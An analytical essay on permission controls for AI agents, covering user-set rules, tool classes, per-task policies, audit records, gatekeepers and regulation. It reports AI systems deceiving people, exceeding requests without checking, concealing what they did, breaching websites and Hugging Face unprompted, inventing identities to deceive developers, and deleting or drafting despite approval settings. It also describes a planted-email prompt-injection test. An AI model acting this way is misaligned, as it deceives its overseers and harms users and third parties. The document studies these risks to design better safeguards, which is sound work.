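People can recognize a consequential tool before it causes an accident. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three people independently labelled 120 tools from a collection of 538, using only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. They recorded what the tool could do (such as delete, send or spend), how sensitive its data was, and whether it affected anyone besides the user. Agreement was 0.88 for the kind of action and 0.89 for the other two labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a strong result because Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools. However, the labels depend on developers describing their tools honestly, since the annotators never ran them.

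Vendors also still write rules before a product has a record of accidents. In September 2026 OpenAI announced dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules for taking action, Custom Rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts.

Another argument, also inferred from the phone record, is that agent designers can avoid phone companies' mistakes because they know about them. Some clearly do, since Yan cites the 2012 Berkeley study of Android's install-time warnings, and other researchers on agent permissions cite the procedure that Felt and colleagues proposed the same year. But the long wait for a contacts picker shows that knowing a remedy does not guarantee using it.

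Yan's main experiment raises a different problem. In it, 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as an attempt to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. Another saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven that overreached. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

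The group that set rules in advance got the least protection, blocking about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed everything and 54% for those who had the model's help. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. Every request for private information in the test overreached, so a "never" rule would have blocked no appropriate requests, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They could not have known that when they made the rule. All three groups reported feeling in control.

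The test took about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or data at risk. The gap between the rule-setting group and the group helped by a model was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Even so, the results suggest that identifying dangerous tool classes early is easier than choosing rules that prevent dangerous actions. A vendor can set deletion to "ask first" before any harm occurs, but users may still approve a seriously damaging deletion.

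### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what people asked without checking with them. Kobie adds that it did not tell people about some things it had done or failed to do. These faults mattered more because, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, observers had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

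The decision is good evidence that a vendor can act on its own tests before releasing a product to the public, even at a commercial cost. Jackson, who otherwise criticizes OpenAI, credits it for cancelling the model and notes that it did so just before its developer conference.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence that OpenAI acted before any harm. Kobie reports that OpenAI had by then admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several US government websites, and leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. In July, its models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security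 incident* reports that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July and now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The earlier incidents may therefore have made OpenAI stricter about GPT-6.1 Astra.

Withholding a model also differs from classing a tool because it prevents everything that model might do, useful or dangerous, but does not change what other models may do with the same tools. A tool class would limit one kind of action for every model. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, for example, stayed on sale. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, including inventing identities to deceive software developers.

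OpenAI also avoided the main obstacle to tightening a tool's class, because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies can also withhold a model for only a short time. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The faults OpenAI found are a reason to enforce tool classes outside the model, since a model that tends not to check back may not ask for confirmation. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her inbox.

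### The case against fixed classes

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that fixed rules suit agents badly. In their example, whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email says, why the user wants it gone, and whether the account is for work or private use. They think smartphone permissions were imperfect but good enough because older software did a limited range of things. A general assistant does so many kinds of tasks that any single rule about deletion will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

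Conseca is a proposed system that writes a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request along with information the developer trusts, such as the names of the user's folders, and lists what the agent may do. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list and blocks anything not on it. When the task was to answer urgent work emails, the prototype let the agent send messages only from the user's address, to addresses at the company, and with "urgent" in the subject line, and did not let it delete anything. The model that writes the policy never reads incoming mail, so an attacker cannot change the policy by sending a message.

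Tsai and Bagdasarian, who work at Google, tried the prototype on 20 tasks involving files and email.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

In a security test of Conseca, a planted email asked its reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca permitted forwarding only when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

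This supports their argument less than the table suggests. They wrote the tasks themselves, and both fixed policies were crude. They did not test the obvious alternative, a fixed rule that the agent must ask before sending anything, which might also have stopped the forwarding. Conseca also has trouble with a request like "do what my manager's email says", because the model that writes the policy cannot see the email.

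Other researchers have asked whose preferences a rule should follow. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a vendor that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service and fail to protect someone who never wants to share the details. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, found that people's permission decisions depended heavily on how sensitive the data was and who would receive it. They proposed predicting each user's answer and asking only when the prediction was uncertain, but warned that unclear instructions could lead to wrong predictions.

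*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a simpler approach, which is to separate the contexts an agent works in. An assistant would hold one credential for work and another for private life, and a service could refuse an action that crossed between them, such as using information from work documents to fill in a personal form.

Combinations of calls, such as reading a customer table and then sending an email, are harder to judge. Conseca checks calls one at a time, so it could miss a leak if the task required both calls. Some of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed label the data itself and stop anything private from reaching a public destination, however many steps the agent takes.

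None of these proposals is ready to replace classes. None fully achieved all three qualities that Michael and Roesner looked for: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session, a problem similar to one Android users had before 2015.

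Writing a policy for each task also doesn't determine whether protection comes before or after harm. Someone still has to decide which information the system should trust and which example policies it should imitate, and a vendor might not improve those choices until something goes wrong. Conseca's rule of blocking whatever the policy does not allow, however, was chosen in advance.

### Can people see the harm and trace it?

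The public learned of Path's uploads only because Thampi happened to inspect the app's traffic, but the owner of a deleted database usually notices as soon as the software that depends on it fails. Agents can also leave better records than phone apps did. In a May article on how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) wrote that security teams need telemetry (automatic activity records) that explains an agent's behaviour. OpenAI says its Presence agents for businesses can include session records and action histories, depending on the deployment.

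Vendors can learn more quickly when harm is visible, but they would still be learning after it had happened. They may also focus on preventing deletions and neglect leaks, which are much harder to notice because the original data stays in place, as it did when phones uploaded data. Jackson writes that when OpenAI's agents accessed Australian medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

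Records help only if someone can read them. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. They found in the browser's developer console, where few users would look, that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval.

If deletions attract most of the attention, vendors may guard against accidental ones while leaving agents free to read and share private data. Comparing how people discovered a large sample of deletions and leaks would show whether this is likely. If owners or vendors found leaks almost as quickly as deletions, agents would have escaped the phone pattern. If outsiders found most of the leaks months later, a rule on data access would probably have to wait until an outsider like Thampi exposed a leak.

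### Who could act as gatekeeper?

Agents have no equivalent of Apple or Google. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully cover what the tools do. Rules can differ even within one product. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action its permissions covered. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and the model opened Gmail freely.

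The best reply is that the maker of the software that carries MCP calls can impose a class on any tool, even without approving it before publication, because that software can stop the calls. Yan built a working example, in which a language model reads each tool's description and assigns it to one or more categories. In a simulation where the user had banned a whole category, the system missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11%, but the system then held up 7% of the permitted tools.

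The model was also inconsistent. Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels across runs. Yan concluded that the model was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive it.

The services that agents use may be better placed to set the rules. Railway's delay, for example, now works even when an agent bypasses labelled tools, as the one at PocketOS did. A bank or an email provider could also set its own rules for agents, especially if agents carried the separate credentials that *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* describes. But each service can protect only what it holds, so users would depend on many gatekeepers rather than one or two.

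Researchers could test how much this matters by giving the leading agents the same hundred tools, some with false labels, and recording which calls each agent makes without asking the user. If the agents mostly agreed, the market would have a shared standard in practice. If they differed widely, a scandal at one company might not make users of the others any safer.

### Can anyone undo the harm?

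Waiting for harm is a defensible policy if mistakes are easy to reverse. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel or a chance to undo the action afterwards. A vendor could then let agents work freely, see what goes wrong and tighten the rules later.

But much of what agents do is as hard to reverse as copying an address book. A user cannot make a leaked image private again or be sure that nobody read a message sent by mistake. Presence also offers rollback, but OpenAI describes rollback as a control for new versions of an agent. Restoring an old version may stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it does not undo the original mistake.

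Even deletions vary in how much the owner can recover, depending on which copies exist. This supports the argument for judging tool calls by context, although a vendor could handle the variation with a fairly simple rule, such as letting an agent delete freely only where the owner has recently tested a backup.

Whether vendors can reasonably wait for harm before adding restrictions may therefore depend on the tool. They can learn from experience with deletions that can be reversed, but with payments, publication and private data, other people would bear the losses while vendors learned. Checking this would require incident reports that state what share of the loss the owner recovered, and how quickly. If nearly everyone got their files back within a day, there would be little reason to restrict deletion early, but a few unrecoverable losses among many small ones would be a strong argument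 against waiting.

### Will law or standards come first?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing approval rules before harm, because it requires human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties also depend mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, so they usually would not cover an agent that tidies someone's inbox or edits their code.

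Rules for the most advanced models came sooner. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. A company could assess all of these dangers carefully and still let its agent delete a customer's database without asking for permission.

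Voluntary standards could fill the gap, and OpenAI has promised to work on them with other leading developers "with or without government support". But that promise, too, is about frontier AI in general. Jackson thinks voluntary action is not enough and wants governments to decide whether models are safe to release. Under that system, a government would have made the GPT-6.1 Astra decision instead of OpenAI, but the system would not have determined which tools need approval.

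In October 2026 OpenAI urged governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. It supported this call for early action by citing the Hugging Face intrusion and other past misconduct by its own models. Harm may therefore prompt new standards as well as restrictions on tools.

The counterargument is that a law can influence companies before it applies, because they need time to prepare. The history of smartphone permissions supports this only modestly, since the FTC staff's advice on prompts was not binding and Google had other reasons to act. A fixed legal deadline might have more effect.

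The timing of future changes should show whether the law or accidents influence vendors more. If vendors tighten their approval rules in the months before December 2027, including for products that have had no accidents, the law will have influenced them to some extent. Its influence will have been small if the changes keep coming a few days after a deleted database makes the news. Vendors could make this easy to check by publishing a dated history of their default approval rules.
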